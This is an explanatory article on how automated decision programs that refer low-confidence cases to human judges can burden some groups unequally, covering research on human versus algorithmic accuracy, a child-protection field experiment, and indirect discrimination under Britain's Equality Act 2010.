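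A program that applies the same confidence threshold to everyone can still refer some groups to a human more often than others. Sargeant and colleagues argue that a program is often less certain about people from groups with little or poor training data. Women and people from racialised communities may therefore wait for a human decision more often. Sargeant and colleagues draw on earlier research and two case studies, on consumer loans and the risk of reoffending, but provide no new measurements of referral rates.

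Referral helps these people only if judges decide their cases more accurately than the program would. Suppose the program would be right in 75 of 100 uncertain cases from one group. If judges are right in 90 of them, referral prevents 15 wrong decisions, which may justify the delay. If judges share a prejudice against the group and are right in only 70, referral adds five wrong decisions as well as the delay. An accuracy figure averaged across all groups could hide this harm.

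Human review does not reliably correct a program's bias. In an American bail study described in *Man and machine*, only some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations. Those who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although such an address did little to predict misconduct. People may also be worse off when officials decide without a program's help. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with 4,681 cases, some child-protection teams could consult an algorithm when deciding which reports to investigate. Decisions made with the algorithm halved disparities in harm to children by race, ethnicity, gender and social position.

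The argument in *Unequal Uncertainty* is strongest for predictions. Nobody can yet observe whether a borrower will repay, so a loan officer may have no more information than the program. By contrast, a judge deciding whether a telephone call took place can question the people who were supposedly on it. Referral also gives the customer a chance to add evidence, which may most help people whose circumstances are poorly represented in the program's data.

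Unequal referral can still be unlawful. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues think longer waits and less consistent decisions could count as a particular disadvantage. An agency would then have to explain why it had not tried something less harmful, such as recalibrating the program for the affected group. Public authorities must also investigate possible bias. In a case about police facial recognition, the Court of Appeal held that failing to do so was itself a breach of their equality duty.

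An agency should compare referral rates, waiting times and the accuracy of final decisions for each group. It should also separate referrals caused by the program's low confidence from those caused by a factual dispute. If one group's rate is high because the program misreads that group's documents, the agency should improve the program. If the rate is high because members of that group more often deny what the other side says, cutting referrals to make the rates equal would take hearings away from people who need them.
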